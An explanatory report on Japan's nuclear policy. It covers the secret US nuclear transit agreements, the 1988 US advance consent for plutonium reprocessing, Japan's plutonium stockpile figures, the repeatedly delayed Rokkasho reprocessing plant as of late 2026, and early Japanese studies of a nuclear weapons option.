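The panel's verdict on Okinawa is harder to accept. The panel argued that the minute did not go far beyond the communiqué. This is weak, because the communiqué only preserved the American right to ask, while in the minute Sato promised to say yes. The panel also argued that Sato apparently never passed the minute on to his successors, which is a good reason to doubt that it bound later governments.

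The investigators could not find the initialled original of the 1960 record or the minutes of the final talks on Korea, and the ministry had no copy of the Okinawa minute. The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010) reports that Kazuhiko Togo, Fumihiko's son and a former head of the ministry's treaties bureau, told the Diet he had left his successor 58 documents on the secret pact in five red file boxes. A newspaper had reported in 2009 that officials ordered such papers destroyed before Japan's freedom of information law took effect in 2001. The panel could not confirm this and called for an inquiry.

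The secret exception applied only to the third principle. Nothing in these papers suggests that Japan made or acquired nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors were checking Japan's nuclear material, but nobody outside the US armed forces could check what American ships carried. As defence minister, Munenori Akagi had assured the Diet that nuclear-armed ships would require consultation, though he suspected even then that such ships were calling at Japanese ports. He said in 1981 that Japan had no authority to inspect the ships and could only trust the Americans.

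### After the weapons left the ships

President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. After that, the difference between the American and Japanese readings of "introduction" no longer mattered in practice for warships visiting Japan. The withdrawal also made disclosure safer in 2010, but the difference would matter again if the United States returned such weapons to sea, as it plans to do with a new cruise missile.

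On the day the panel reported, Okada said he could not rule out that nuclear weapons had entered Japan, but that the government would keep the three principles. The Japan Institute of International Affairs, a foreign policy institute in Tokyo, noted reports that the government had begun to reconsider its rule of refusing every American request to bring nuclear weapons in. Two days after the panel's report, a member of the Diet asked Okada what would happen if an aircraft carrying nuclear weapons had to land in Japan during a conflict.

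Okada gave his fullest answer to the lower house's foreign affairs committee on 17 March. He said that if Japan could not be protected in an emergency without a temporary port call by ships carrying nuclear weapons, the government of the day would have to make the decision, stake its own survival on it and explain it to the public. Takakazu Kuriyama, a ministry official, had proposed something similar in a secret memorandum in 1981. Okada's exception was narrower than the tacit one, which had covered routine peacetime visits, and it required a Japanese government to take responsibility for letting the weapons in.

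## Why did the United States let Japan separate plutonium?

The United States let Japan separate plutonium because American officials wanted to protect the alliance and thought Japan unlikely to build a bomb. The United States had a legal say over most of the fuel in Japan's reactors, and in 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration tried to use that power to stop Japan from separating plutonium. In 1988 Washington gave advance approval for thirty years of reprocessing, an arrangement called programmatic consent.

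### How a supplier gains a veto

A country that sells nuclear fuel can attach conditions that still apply long after the sale. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act lists the guarantees a buyer must give in its cooperation agreement with the United States. Congress tightened these requirements in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. *B-230201* (1988), a legal opinion by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explains the two guarantees that matter most for plutonium. The buyer may not reprocess American material without prior American approval, or send it to another country ("retransfer" it) without American consent.

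These consent rights also cover what the buyer makes with American supplies. If a utility burns Australian uranium in a reactor bought from the United States, it needs American approval to extract the plutonium.

Japan's earlier agreement, from 1968, gave Washington less control over reprocessing. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) noted in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, a memorandum for the secretary of state, that the United States had a say only in whether inspectors could safeguard the plant effectively. But the two governments had to decide that jointly, so Washington could hold up a plant by declining to sign.

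### The dispute over Tokai

The plant was a pilot facility at Tokai-mura, on the coast north-east of Tokyo. According to the State Department briefing paper *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility* (November 1980), American officials had urged Japan to build it in the late 1960s. India's nuclear test of 1974 changed their minds about reprocessing. Carter deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and wanted other countries to pause too. By then the Tokai plant was almost finished. Carter called it uneconomical, but The Japan Times (2003) reports that his administration's real fear was the plutonium.

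Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the plant a matter of life and death for Japan, which imported most of its energy. The American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, warned that relations would suffer badly without a compromise. In the summer of 1977 a joint team of experts spent two weeks examining fourteen ways to run the plant and found none that would reliably prevent diversion. The State Department then gave Carter three options:

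- Run the plant as designed, with a limited amount of American fuel, while inspectors tested better safeguards. This would cost about $15 million.
- Run it as designed on about 70 tonnes of fuel, then switch to a major experiment in coprocessing, which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium. With debt and interest, this could cost up to $380 million.
- Keep it shut until engineers had rebuilt it for coprocessing only, at a cost of up to $400 million.

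The coprocessing-only plan fitted Carter's policy best, but it could have voided the French builder's warranties, and Japan would have resented a condition that the United States had not imposed on Europe. Carter chose to let the plant start and require the experiment later. In the talks that followed, Japan won a two-year postponement of the decision on coprocessing. In return, it delayed a plant for converting plutonium into solid oxide, for which it had already paid a West German firm $5 million.

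The September 1977 settlement allowed Japan to reprocess 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel at Tokai. Japan also agreed to consult Washington before making any major move towards a second, much larger plant. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Japan would store the plutonium for the first two years instead of turning it into fuel.

The 99-tonne limit gave Washington leverage each time Japan approached it. By November 1980 Japan had used about 79 tonnes and expected to reach the limit by early March. A telegram from the State Department (1981) records an interim deal that let Japan reprocess another 50 tonnes if it took no steps towards a new plant before June. But using this leverage meant repeatedly threatening to idle an ally's plant.

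### From single approvals to a standing one

Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the Tokai settlement for Carter, concluded that the case-by-case approach was doing more harm than good. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) reproduces the argument he started inside the administration in 1980. Smith wanted to give close allies with advanced nuclear programmes approval for several years at a time. He argued that Japan could already separate plutonium at Tokai, so obstructing it would do "major damage" to relations and little for non-proliferation. Allies had come to see the United States as an unreliable supplier. Japan was also paying 27 per cent of the construction costs of new reprocessing plants in Europe, and would lose heavily if Washington stopped it from sending fuel there.

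Gerald Oplinger, on the National Security Council staff, thought Smith exaggerated the diplomatic danger. He believed the nuclear bureaucracies in allied countries cared about the issue much more than their governments did. He also thought Smith underrated American leverage, since Washington controlled virtually all the fuel meant for Japan's next plant and more than half of the fuel that new French and British plants could process. He warned that if those plants went ahead, they would produce several hundred tonnes of surplus plutonium by 2000. Even the Japanese Atomic Energy Research Institute concluded at the time that Japan did not need a second plant.

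Carter lost the November 1980 election before Smith's proposal could take effect, and President Ronald Reagan adopted much the same policy. The National Security Archive (2019) quotes Mansfield, who stayed on as ambassador, calling the American restrictions a "thorn in the Japanese side". In October 1981 the two governments agreed that Tokai could run at its full capacity of 210 tonnes of fuel a year. In the same agreement (United Nations Treaty Series, *Joint determination for reprocessing of special nuclear material of United States origin*, 1989), they promised to work out a long-term arrangement by the end of 1984, but they missed that deadline by almost three years.

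### What the 1988 agreement allows

The two governments signed their new *Agreement for Cooperation* on 4 November 1987, and it took effect in July 1988. It allows Japan to reprocess American-origin material "if the parties agree". A separate implementing agreement, which took effect at the same time, gives that consent for as long as the main agreement lasts. The consent covers reprocessing and storing plutonium in Japan, as well as shipping spent fuel to Europe and returning the plutonium to Japan.

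The consent applies to facilities named in annexes. The reprocessing plants listed were Tokai, Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France. Other lists covered reactors and laboratories that held plutonium, power stations that could send away spent fuel, and plants Japan was still planning. To bring a planned plant under the consent, Japan had to notify Washington that it had agreed safeguards with the IAEA and would maintain physical protection. For a new type of plant, the safeguards also had to follow a concept the two governments had already agreed. Washington then had thirty days to send an acknowledgment, which could state only that it had received the notice. Under this procedure, Japan could add the much larger plant it later built at Rokkasho.

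IAEA safeguards must cover all nuclear material in Japan. If the IAEA stopped applying them, the two governments would have to arrange an equivalent system. Anyone storing 2 kg or more of plutonium must keep it in a guarded area open only to people vetted for trustworthiness. Japan may not use the material for explosives, research on explosives or any military purpose.

Suppose a Japanese utility wants to send ten tonnes of spent fuel to La Hague and bring back the plutonium. Plutonium makes up about 1 per cent of the fuel, so the utility would get back roughly 100 kg, or twelve significant quantities.

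| Stage | Case-by-case approval | Programmatic consent |
|---|---|---|
| The fuel leaves for France | The US Energy Department considers a request, consults other agencies and needs the State Department's agreement | Japan notifies Washington before the shipment or soon afterwards |
| Congress reviews the shipment | Two committees receive a report and have 15 days of session to react | Congress has no role |
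| The plutonium returns to Japan | Washington considers a second request and must find no significant increase in the risk of proliferation | Japan gives written notice of its transport security measures |
| Washington has doubts | It can refuse the request | It must suspend its general consent |

Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, a critical legal history, says that before 1978 officials granted requests under the older procedure almost automatically. But each request still gave the United States a chance to refuse without breaking an agreement.

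Suspension is much harder. Either government may suspend its consent to prevent a significant increase in the risk of proliferation or in the threat to its own security. Examples include withdrawal from the NPT and a serious breach of safeguards. Officials at the highest level must make the decision, and only "in the most extreme circumstances", after consulting the other government and considering the economic effects. They must also keep the suspension as short and limited as possible. If consent were suspended for material supplied under the 1968 agreement, the United States would have only the weaker rights of that agreement.

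### The fight in Congress

Reagan's message to Congress, published by the Reagan Library (1987), presented the agreement as a gain for non-proliferation. The 1978 Act had directed presidents to renegotiate older agreements to meet its stricter standards, and Reagan called this one the most significant achievement of that effort so far. He had a point, since the new text gave the United States formal rights over storage, retransfer and reprocessing that the 1968 agreement had lacked or left vague. But the implementing agreement gave Japan advance consent for most of the activities those rights covered, starting on the first day.

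Majorities of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee objected to the agreement, as did the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the secretary of defense. The committees asked Reagan either to renegotiate it or to admit that it needed an exemption from section 123. An agreement with an exemption would have needed a vote of approval from Congress, while one without would take effect unless Congress voted against it.

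Much of the legal argument was about "timely warning". Before approving the return of plutonium to a state without nuclear weapons, American officials had to consider above all whether they would learn of any diversion well before that state could make a bomb. The Energy and State departments conceded that Japan had enough material for a bomb and much of the technology. But they argued that to build one, Japan would have to reassign key staff and buy special equipment abroad, and that the United States would notice in time.

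GAO replied that nobody could make this judgement thirty years in advance, because Japan's technical skills, the quality of safeguards and relations between the two countries could all change. It concluded that the agreement met neither the timely-warning standard nor the section 123 requirements on consent. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had already argued, in an assessment sent to Congress with the agreement, that the consent held only while Japan kept to the conditions. The assessment also argued that Congress had up to ninety days to review the whole agreement, compared with fifteen for a single request. GAO considered the longer review irrelevant because Congress would have no say once the agreement was in force.

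Greenberg goes further than GAO, arguing that the Act did not allow advance approval at all. If the agreement itself grants consent, he writes, the result is the same as requiring no consent. GAO found nothing in the Act that clearly ruled out advance approval, and its narrower objection seems to me stronger. GAO also suggested a compromise, in which the agreement would set the conditions and Washington would approve individual requests quickly. That would have given Japan much of the predictability it wanted.

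The courts never ruled on the dispute over the Japanese agreement. The United States had already given advance consent to Sweden, Norway and Finland, but only for reprocessing in Britain and France. Any return of the plutonium still needed separate approval. When members of Congress challenged those agreements in court, a federal judge dismissed the case as a political question. In March 1988 the Senate rejected a resolution against the Japanese agreement by 53 to 30.

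### The leverage Washington kept

The United States can still demand its nuclear material back if Japan explodes a nuclear device, seriously violates its safeguards agreement or breaks the main terms of the 1988 agreement. This includes plutonium made from American fuel, for which the United States would have to pay the market price. A Japanese government that had decided to build a bomb might refuse, but it would risk losing the fuel imports its power stations needed.

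Since 1988 the United States has pressed Japan over its plutonium mostly through diplomacy. *Wagging the Plutonium Dog* (Acton, 2015), a Carnegie Endowment study, recounts that in 1991, after growing concern about its plans, Japan pledged not to separate plutonium that it could not use in its reactors. *Thinking the Unthinkable* (Barnabie and Burnie, 2005), an article opposing Japan's plutonium programme, quotes a cable from that November in which the American embassy called Japan's plan for using the fuel "squishy". The embassy was right to doubt the plan, as Japan's stockpile then grew about fivefold by 2005. The Obama administration later persuaded Japan to send several hundred kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium to the United States. *Nuclear Security Deficiency*, a history of Japan's fuel policy, attributes this largely to American worries about physical protection at Japanese sites.

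The end of the thirty-year term gave Washington another chance to reconsider. NPEC, a non-proliferation policy centre in Washington, published a joint statement by specialists who objected that the stockpile alarmed Japan's neighbours and that Rokkasho would add to it. Neither government asked for a review, and the agreement continued automatically on 17 July 2018. It now has no fixed end date, and The Japan Times (2018) notes that either side can terminate it on six months' notice.

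Japan's obligations would survive termination of the agreement. Japan would still need American consent to reprocess, but the advance consent would apparently lapse, so it would have to start asking again. The promise to make long-term arrangements would also survive, giving Tokyo grounds to demand a replacement.

Japan responded to American concern even though Washington did not give notice. In its energy plan that month, Japan mentioned American calls for action and promised to try to cut its plutonium stockpile (NucNet 2018). Foreign Minister Taro Kono told reporters that Japan had to reduce the stockpile to keep the agreement stable (Associated Press 2018). On 31 July the Japan Atomic Energy Commission announced that the stockpile would shrink. The National Security Archive cites reports that both Chinese and American pressure influenced the decision, and says it was unclear what the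 promise meant in practice.

### A privilege for one ally

Japan obtained a capability that no other state without nuclear weapons now uses. In exchange, it accepted inspection of its entire nuclear programme and continued dependence on an agreement that the United States could end. The United States kept a close ally's goodwill and some influence over its plans, but gave up the power to block individual shipments.

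The bargain also required the United States to treat some allies differently from others. South Korea, also protected by the American nuclear umbrella, may not reprocess under its agreements with the United States, and its government has asked why Japan can. Gerard Smith anticipated this complaint in 1980, writing that if the United States refused to discriminate, it would have to stop exporting altogether or treat Iraq and Libya like Japan and Germany. His answer is reasonable as a judgement of risk, but other governments still cited Japan as a precedent. Acton found that comparisons with Japan were common in Iran's internal debate about limits on its own nuclear programme. A supplier of AI chips that offered similar terms would also have to discriminate between countries, treat them all alike or stop exporting.

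## How much plutonium does Japan hold, and what would Rokkasho add?

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, of which 9.9 tonnes was in Japan. The rest was in Britain (21.7 tonnes) and France (12.8 tonnes), which had reprocessed spent fuel for Japanese utilities. These figures come from the Cabinet Office's *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), the latest in a series the government has published every year since 1994. The total has fallen since 2018, when the government promised to reduce it, but it will probably rise again if a large reprocessing plant opens at Rokkasho, a village in Aomori Prefecture in northern Japan.

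### The stock at the end of 2025

The amount of plutonium in Japan rose from 8.6 to 9.9 tonnes during 2025, although the country separated none and used none in reactors. The increase came from 32 MOX fuel assemblies that left France in November for Kansai Electric's Takahama power station, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026). They contained 1,283 kg of plutonium, or about 40 kg each. The stock in France shrank by almost the same amount, so the shipment did not affect Japan's total holdings at home and abroad. Those fell by 34 kg, mostly through radioactive decay.

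| Location in Japan | Form | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants | MOX powder and plutonium nitrate | 3,781 |
| Fuel fabrication plant | MOX powder and material in process | 3,267 |
| Fuel fabrication plant | Finished fuel | 640 |
| Commercial power stations | Fresh MOX fuel | 1,700 |
| Fast reactors (Joyo and Monju) | Fresh fuel | 411 |
| Research facilities | Mainly fuel for experiments | 113 |
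| Total (after rounding) | | 9,911 |

Japan's spent fuel contains a further 201 tonnes of plutonium, which nobody has separated.

Most of the countries with large civilian plutonium stocks have nuclear weapons. At the end of 2024, Britain held 140.9 tonnes (including the Japanese material), France 113.7, Russia 66.1 and the United States 49.4. China did not report. Germany, which also once planned to recycle it on a large scale, reported none.

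### Why tonnes do not convert into bombs

Inspectors measure plutonium in "significant quantities", a unit of 8 kg. The plutonium in Japan comes to about 1,240 significant quantities, and the whole stock to about 5,550. Newspapers and campaigners often present such numbers as a count of the bombs Japan could build, though the unit is only meant for inspections.

More than three-quarters of Japan's plutonium is in Europe, and Japan could not bring it home without British or French cooperation and a conspicuous sea voyage. Most of the plutonium in Japan is already mixed with uranium, some of it in finished fuel, and technicians would have to separate the two again before using the plutonium in a weapon. The plutonium in Japan is also under IAEA safeguards, and in June 2026 the agency again concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities.

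Supporters and opponents of reprocessing have also long disputed whether Japan's plutonium is good enough for weapons. About 67 per cent of the plutonium in Japan is made up of the fissile isotopes plutonium-239 and plutonium-241. Plutonium made for weapons is usually more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, because military operators remove the fuel from the reactor early. Some supporters argue that "reactor-grade" plutonium from power stations is unsuitable for weapons, and that no country is known to have built an arsenal from it. Opponents cite a 1962 American nuclear test that the US government later said used reactor-grade plutonium. Supporters reply that the term then covered plutonium better suited to weapons than what power stations now produce.

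The US Department of Energy concluded in 1997 that a state could make weapons from reactor-grade plutonium, and the IAEA applies the same 8 kg threshold to it as to weapons-grade plutonium. Specialists still disagree about how hard such a weapon would be to build and how reliable it would be. That disagreement matters for judging Japan's options, but it doesn't justify less stringent inspections.

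The headline number also depends on which plutonium isotopes are counted. Koji Asaishi (2026), who leads the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the Rokkasho plant, estimates that the 2.4 tonnes of fissile plutonium stored there is enough for about 300 bombs. Counting all the isotopes, as the IAEA does, gives about 470 significant quantities for the same material.

### What the plant would do

Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), a company owned mainly by the utilities, built Rokkasho to do on an industrial scale what the pilot plant at Tokai had done, under IAEA inspection and with American advance consent. After separating the plutonium, the plant would combine it with an equal amount of uranium before turning it into powder, so that it would not produce pure plutonium oxide. This step grew out of the American objections to Tokai. A second plant next door would make the powder into MOX fuel.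 JNFL plans to complete that plant in fiscal 2027 and start making fuel in fiscal 2030. (Japanese fiscal years begin in April, so fiscal 2026 ends in March 2027.)

Rokkasho is usually described as able to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and recover about 8 tonnes of plutonium. Recent plans imply somewhat less. Gensuikin (2026), an anti-nuclear campaign group, cites an Atomic Energy Commission estimate of about 6.6 tonnes from 800 tonnes of fuel. In its provisional operating plan of January 2026, JNFL expects to recover 3.2 tonnes from 400 tonnes of fuel, which would be 6.4 tonnes at full capacity. On any of these figures, one year of full operation would yield at least 800 significant quantities, or about two-thirds of what Japan now holds at home.

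### Twenty-seven postponements

The utilities asked Aomori to accept a group of nuclear fuel facilities in July 1984, and the governor agreed the following April. Construction of the Rokkasho reprocessing plant began in April 1993. JNFL first expected to finish in 1997, according to The Nation's *N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant in Northeastern Japan Shown to Press* (2025). It has since changed the completion date 27 times. Asaishi counts 22 changes before the plant passed its main safety review in 2020 and five afterward.

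Many of the early delays came from treating the waste. Reprocessing leaves an intensely radioactive liquid, which JNFL has to mix with molten glass and pour into steel canisters. Tests with real spent fuel began in 2006. In November 2007, metals in the waste that dissolve poorly in glass settled at the bottom of the melter and stopped the work. The following year, a nozzle failed to heat properly, a stirring rod bent and stuck in the melter, and about 6 kg of brick broke off the melter's lining. In January 2009, 149 litres of high-level liquid waste leaked from a pipe. JNFL completed further trials in 2013 and reported that it had solved the problems, but the regulator never reviewed that report.

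The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 led to a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), and stricter rules. JNFL applied for approval under these rules in January 2014 and received the main permit in July 2020. It then had to show, in an application of about 60,000 pages, that the detailed design of each part complied. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) attributes much of the delay to this review, which it calls unprecedented in its detail.

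The earthquake standard has been particularly difficult to meet. JNFL originally designed the plant for ground acceleration of 375 gal and must now show that it can withstand 700 gal. Parts of the building became so contaminated during the tests that workers cannot enter them, and Asaishi argues that JNFL therefore cannot reinforce them. His group wants the courts to stop the plant, but the inaccessible areas also make ordinary inspection harder.

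Tatsujiro Suzuki (2023), in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga*, called Rokkasho's mid-2024 completion target another piece of wishful planning. JNFL abandoned the target in August 2024, partly because it had to finish a new model of the ground under the plant. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) reports that the NRA worried about a "schedule-driven" project.

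Costs have risen with the delays. Asaishi says the estimated cost of reprocessing has risen from 11.5 trillion to 15.9 trillion yen. He also estimates that maintaining the idle plant costs 300 to 500 million yen a day. In *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025), the International Panel on Fissile Materials gives the official reasons for one recent increase, including the new safety rules, the later completion date and inflation.

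### Where the project stands in December 2026

JNFL still officially aims to complete the plant by the end of March 2027. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have announced a 28th postponement, but few people outside the company and the government expect it to meet the date. Aomori's governor, Soichiro Miyashita, said the plant "will definitely be delayed", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, replied that the deadline had not changed.

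On 8 June, JNFL finished explaining its detailed design to the NRA, and the review meeting identified no major outstanding issues. JNFL expected at the time to spend three to four months preparing documents for a corrected application, according to the industry ministry's minutes of 18 June 2026. The NRA still has to approve the application and the plant's operating safety rules. JNFL also has to finish construction work, connect new equipment to old, hold accident drills and pass the final inspections. At a meeting with officials on 6 August, the company promised to tell Aomori promptly if the schedule had to change.

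The liquid waste left from earlier tests makes completion by March 2027 look even less likely. The plant holds 229 cubic metres of it, enough for about 442 canisters of glass, whereas the trials of 2012 and 2013 produced 55 canisters. JNFL had planned to treat this waste after completing the plant, but in the summer it proposed starting earlier to reduce the risk and check that the equipment worked. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said in May that as much of the waste as possible needed to be treated, but in July he said he had not asked for this to happen before completion.

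In questions that Friends of the Earth Japan (2026) published for a meeting on 1 September, campaigners argued that JNFL should solidify all the liquid waste before completion. JNFL's schedule allowed seven or eight months for the work. To finish by March, JNFL would have needed to start by the end of August, but its talks with the regulator were still going on in September. If JNFL can leave most of the waste until after completion, that would remove this obstacle but not the others.

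JNFL defines completion as the point when the NRA confirms the final inspections, at which time the plant would not yet be separating plutonium. Operation begins later, when the plant starts cutting up new spent fuel, which JNFL has scheduled for the second half of fiscal 2027.

### The 2018 pledge and the arithmetic

The Atomic Energy Commission's July 2018 plutonium-reduction policy requires companies to match the plutonium they recover to the amount they can use, and to publish their plans every year. It also calls on them to reduce the stocks in Britain and France. The 2018 level, about 47.3 tonnes, became the ceiling. The organisation that commissions reprocessing must consider the balance between supply and use when it decides how much fuel Rokkasho will process, and the industry minister must approve its plan.

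The stock has fallen by 2.9 tonnes, or 6 per cent, since then. The Commission's latest projection, published in March 2026, starts with the 44.4 tonnes held at the end of fiscal 2025. For each year it adds the plutonium that Rokkasho could recover and subtracts what Takahama is expected to use.

| Fiscal year | Recovered (tonnes) | Used (tonnes) | Stock at end of year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
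| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 44.4 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| 2027 | up to 0.6 | 0.7 | 43.6 |
| 2028 | up to 1.4 | 0 | up to 45.0 |

By March 2029 Japan could therefore hold more plutonium than in 2025, though still less than the ceiling. The Commission calls this increase temporary, because plutonium recovered at Rokkasho will take about four years to reach a power station as fuel. It wants operators to show that the stock will fall later. If Rokkasho does not open during this period and Takahama uses its fuel as planned, the stock would fall to 43.0 tonnes. Another postponement would therefore help Japan keep its 2018 promise for the next few years.

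In the longer term, Japan has too few reactors to use the plutonium Rokkasho could produce. Planners originally intended it mainly for fast breeder reactors, which would make more plutonium than they consumed. Monju, the prototype, ran for only short periods after 1994, and the government decided in 2016 to close it. The utilities have since relied on burning MOX in ordinary reactors. Four can now do so: Takahama 3 and 4, Ikata 3 and Genkai 3. Planning documents submitted to the Atomic Energy Commission give their combined plutonium use as about 2.1 tonnes a year, roughly a third of Rokkasho's output at full capacity.

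If Rokkasho ran at that capacity and the four reactors used 2.1 tonnes, the stock would grow by more than 4 tonnes a year and, from today's 44.4 tonnes, reach the ceiling in about eight months. To keep the stock from growing, JNFL could reprocess only about 260 tonnes of fuel a year, which would raise the cost per tonne at an already expensive plant. JNFL plans to reprocess 400 tonnes in fiscal 2030, and even that, half the plant's capacity, would produce more plutonium than the reactors use at present.

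Actual use is lower still. At the end of 2025 neither Ikata nor Genkai had any fresh MOX fuel. Nearly half of Japan's plutonium is in Britain, which closed its MOX factory in 2011 and so cannot currently turn the material into fuel. Burning MOX in more reactors would use more plutonium, and on 24 June 2026 Chugoku Electric opened talks about using it at its Shimane 2 reactor, according to minutes from neighbouring Tottori Prefecture. But each reactor needs NRA approval and local government support, and Asaishi estimates that MOX fuel costs more than ten times as much as uranium fuel.

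Under the policy, the industry minister can limit reprocessing to prevent plutonium from accumulating, and present plans stay below the ceiling. Enforcing the limit would become difficult after the plant opened, because JNFL and Aomori would want it to run and the minister would have to keep it mostly idle.

### Why Japan does not cancel it

In the Carnegie Endowment study that traced Japan's earlier plutonium promises, James Acton explained the project's survival as a form of entrapment. He argued that the government and the utilities continue reprocessing largely because the arrangements that keep Japan's reactors running depend on it. To avoid a crisis over spent fuel, they could end up separating plutonium they do not need.

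Aomori Prefecture agreed to receive spent fuel as raw material for reprocessing, and successive governors have insisted that it must not become the place where Japan leaves its nuclear waste. Under a 1998 memorandum, JNFL must take steps, including removing the spent fuel, if reprocessing becomes too difficult. The prefecture also stores canisters of nuclear waste set in glass that were returned from Europe and are supposed to leave within 30 to 50 years. Japan has not chosen a final site for them, but the first stage of a survey began on the remote island of Minamitorishima in May 2026.

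Rokkasho used this leverage in 2012, when the government was preparing to phase out nuclear power during the 2030s. The village assembly resolved that if reprocessing ended, the village would demand the removal of the spent fuel and refuse further waste from Europe. A week later, the government announced a strategy that kept reprocessing, even though a country without reactors would have little use for the plutonium.

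The central government still has to reassure the prefecture regularly. JAIF notes that a council of ministers and Aomori's governor has met 13 times since 1997, whenever a new prime minister took office or the project reached a turning point. Aomori also has reasons to want the plant, which brings jobs and tax revenue.

Space for spent fuel is the other constraint. At the end of 2025 the pools and other stores at Japan's power stations held 17,080 tonnes, 78 per cent of their capacity. Takahama was 90 per cent full and Ohi 91 per cent, and the utilities expect both to be full in about five years. An operator that cannot remove spent fuel eventually has to stop its reactor. The Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant* (2026) made the same point when Tokyo Electric restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where the utilities also expect the stores to fill. The government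 wants more nuclear power, and nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports a target of up to 14 replacement reactors by the 2050s.

Rokkasho's storage pool holds 2,968 tonnes of spent fuel and has room for 3,000, so it can take almost no more until the plant begins to operate. The utilities now stay in the project mainly because of the threat that Aomori would otherwise send this fuel back. The power stations have about 4,800 tonnes of free space in total, enough for all of it, but much of that space is at the wrong stations, and each host community would have to accept the returned fuel. The constraint is therefore more political than physical, but reactors could still close if a government ignored the politics.

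Past spending on Rokkasho adds to the pressure to continue, although on a strict economic view it should not affect the decision. JNFL depends on payments for reprocessing, which came to 168.2 billion yen in fiscal 2025, and Asaishi expects it would go bankrupt without them. If Japan abandoned the plant, the utilities would have to acknowledge losses on it and reclassify spent fuel that they now treat as a resource. Asaishi also quotes the late Kaoru Yosano, a former cabinet minister, as saying that nobody believed reprocessing would work properly, but that the promise of it let the country put off its waste problem for thirty years. The remark describes the incentive well, though it comes second hand from a critic's book and Yosano did not run fuel policy.

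Opponents suspect that some officials also want to keep a latent nuclear capability. That may be true, but entrapment could have kept the project going for decades even if Japan did not want a bomb, so the project's persistence is weak evidence of hedging.

### Dry casks as a way out

Critics of reprocessing propose keeping spent fuel in dry casks. After the fuel has cooled in a pool for several years, operators can move it into these thick metal containers, where air removes the remaining heat without pumps. The casks can hold the fuel safely for decades while the government finds a disposal site. Using them would free space in the pools without separating any plutonium, and they are much cheaper than a reprocessing plant. The fuel's strong radiation would also continue to protect its plutonium from theft.

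Japan already uses the method. A cask storage facility opened in November 2024 at Mutsu, also in Aomori, and Kansai Electric is seeking Fukui Prefecture's consent to build others at its power stations. Under its June 2026 spent-fuel plan, the company also intends to send some fuel to France from fiscal 2027 and open an interim storage facility elsewhere by about 2030.

The government supports dry casks as a step before reprocessing but rejects them as a replacement for it. In its energy plans, it argues that recycling makes better use of uranium, reduces the volume of high-level waste and shortens the time the waste remains highly toxic. Japan imports its uranium, but MOX now saves little of it, and at current prices the saving falls far short of the cost. The waste benefits also depend partly on what happens to used MOX fuel, which is hotter than ordinary spent fuel and which Rokkasho cannot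 reprocess under its current design. Japan is still studying how to recycle it.

The government's political argument is stronger. Communities accept casks of spent fuel because they expect the fuel to leave, and Rokkasho is where it is supposed to go. In March 2026, Aomori Prefecture told Tokyo Electric that it could not confirm that conditions were right for interim storage at Mutsu while the Rokkasho review's progress remained uncertain. Kansai Electric has promised Fukui a revised plan for removing its fuel if Rokkasho falls behind again. To replace reprocessing with dry storage, the government would have to persuade these communities to accept casks without Rokkasho as the next destination, and probably to keep them much longer.

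## Did Japan keep the bomb option on purpose, and how close is it to a bomb?

Some Japanese officials and politicians tried to keep the option of building a bomb open, and a few put this in writing. No published document shows that any Japanese government built or ran the country's nuclear industry for that purpose. Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a bomb range from six months to a decade or more, largely because some analysts mean a single device and others mean a force that could survive an enemy attack.

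### What the internal studies asked

After China tested its first bomb in 1964, the Japanese government looked into building its own. According to NTI, Sato commissioned a secret study in 1968, and its existence leaked in 1994. *Japan and America's Nuclear Posture*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that an independent panel of four academics carried out the study. Their first report, in 1968, covered technology and cost and found that Japan could build a small number of bombs without difficulty. The second, in 1970, covered strategy and diplomacy. The panel concluded that nuclear weapons would make Japan less secure and that American protection was enough.

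Between those two reports, the Foreign Ministry produced a paper that is much stronger evidence for deliberate hedging. Its Foreign Policy Planning Committee, made up of deputy directors-general from each division, met once or twice a month from May to September 1969 to draft a basis for diplomacy in the 1970s. In Hughes's translation, the committee wrote that Japan would not hold nuclear weapons "for the present" but should "always maintain the economic and technological potential to manufacture a nuclear device" and not let others restrain it. The version that Samuels and Schoff quote in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge* adds that this would apply whether or not Japan joined the NPT.

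Kumao Kaneko, who helped prepare the paper, told Hughes in 2005 that its position had significant support in both the ministry and the Diet. Hughes dates these views to before the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, but Sato had announced the principles almost two years before the paper. The paper's advice was compatible with the principles, which renounced the bomb but did not forbid being able to make one. The officials were only giving advice and could not commit the cabinet.

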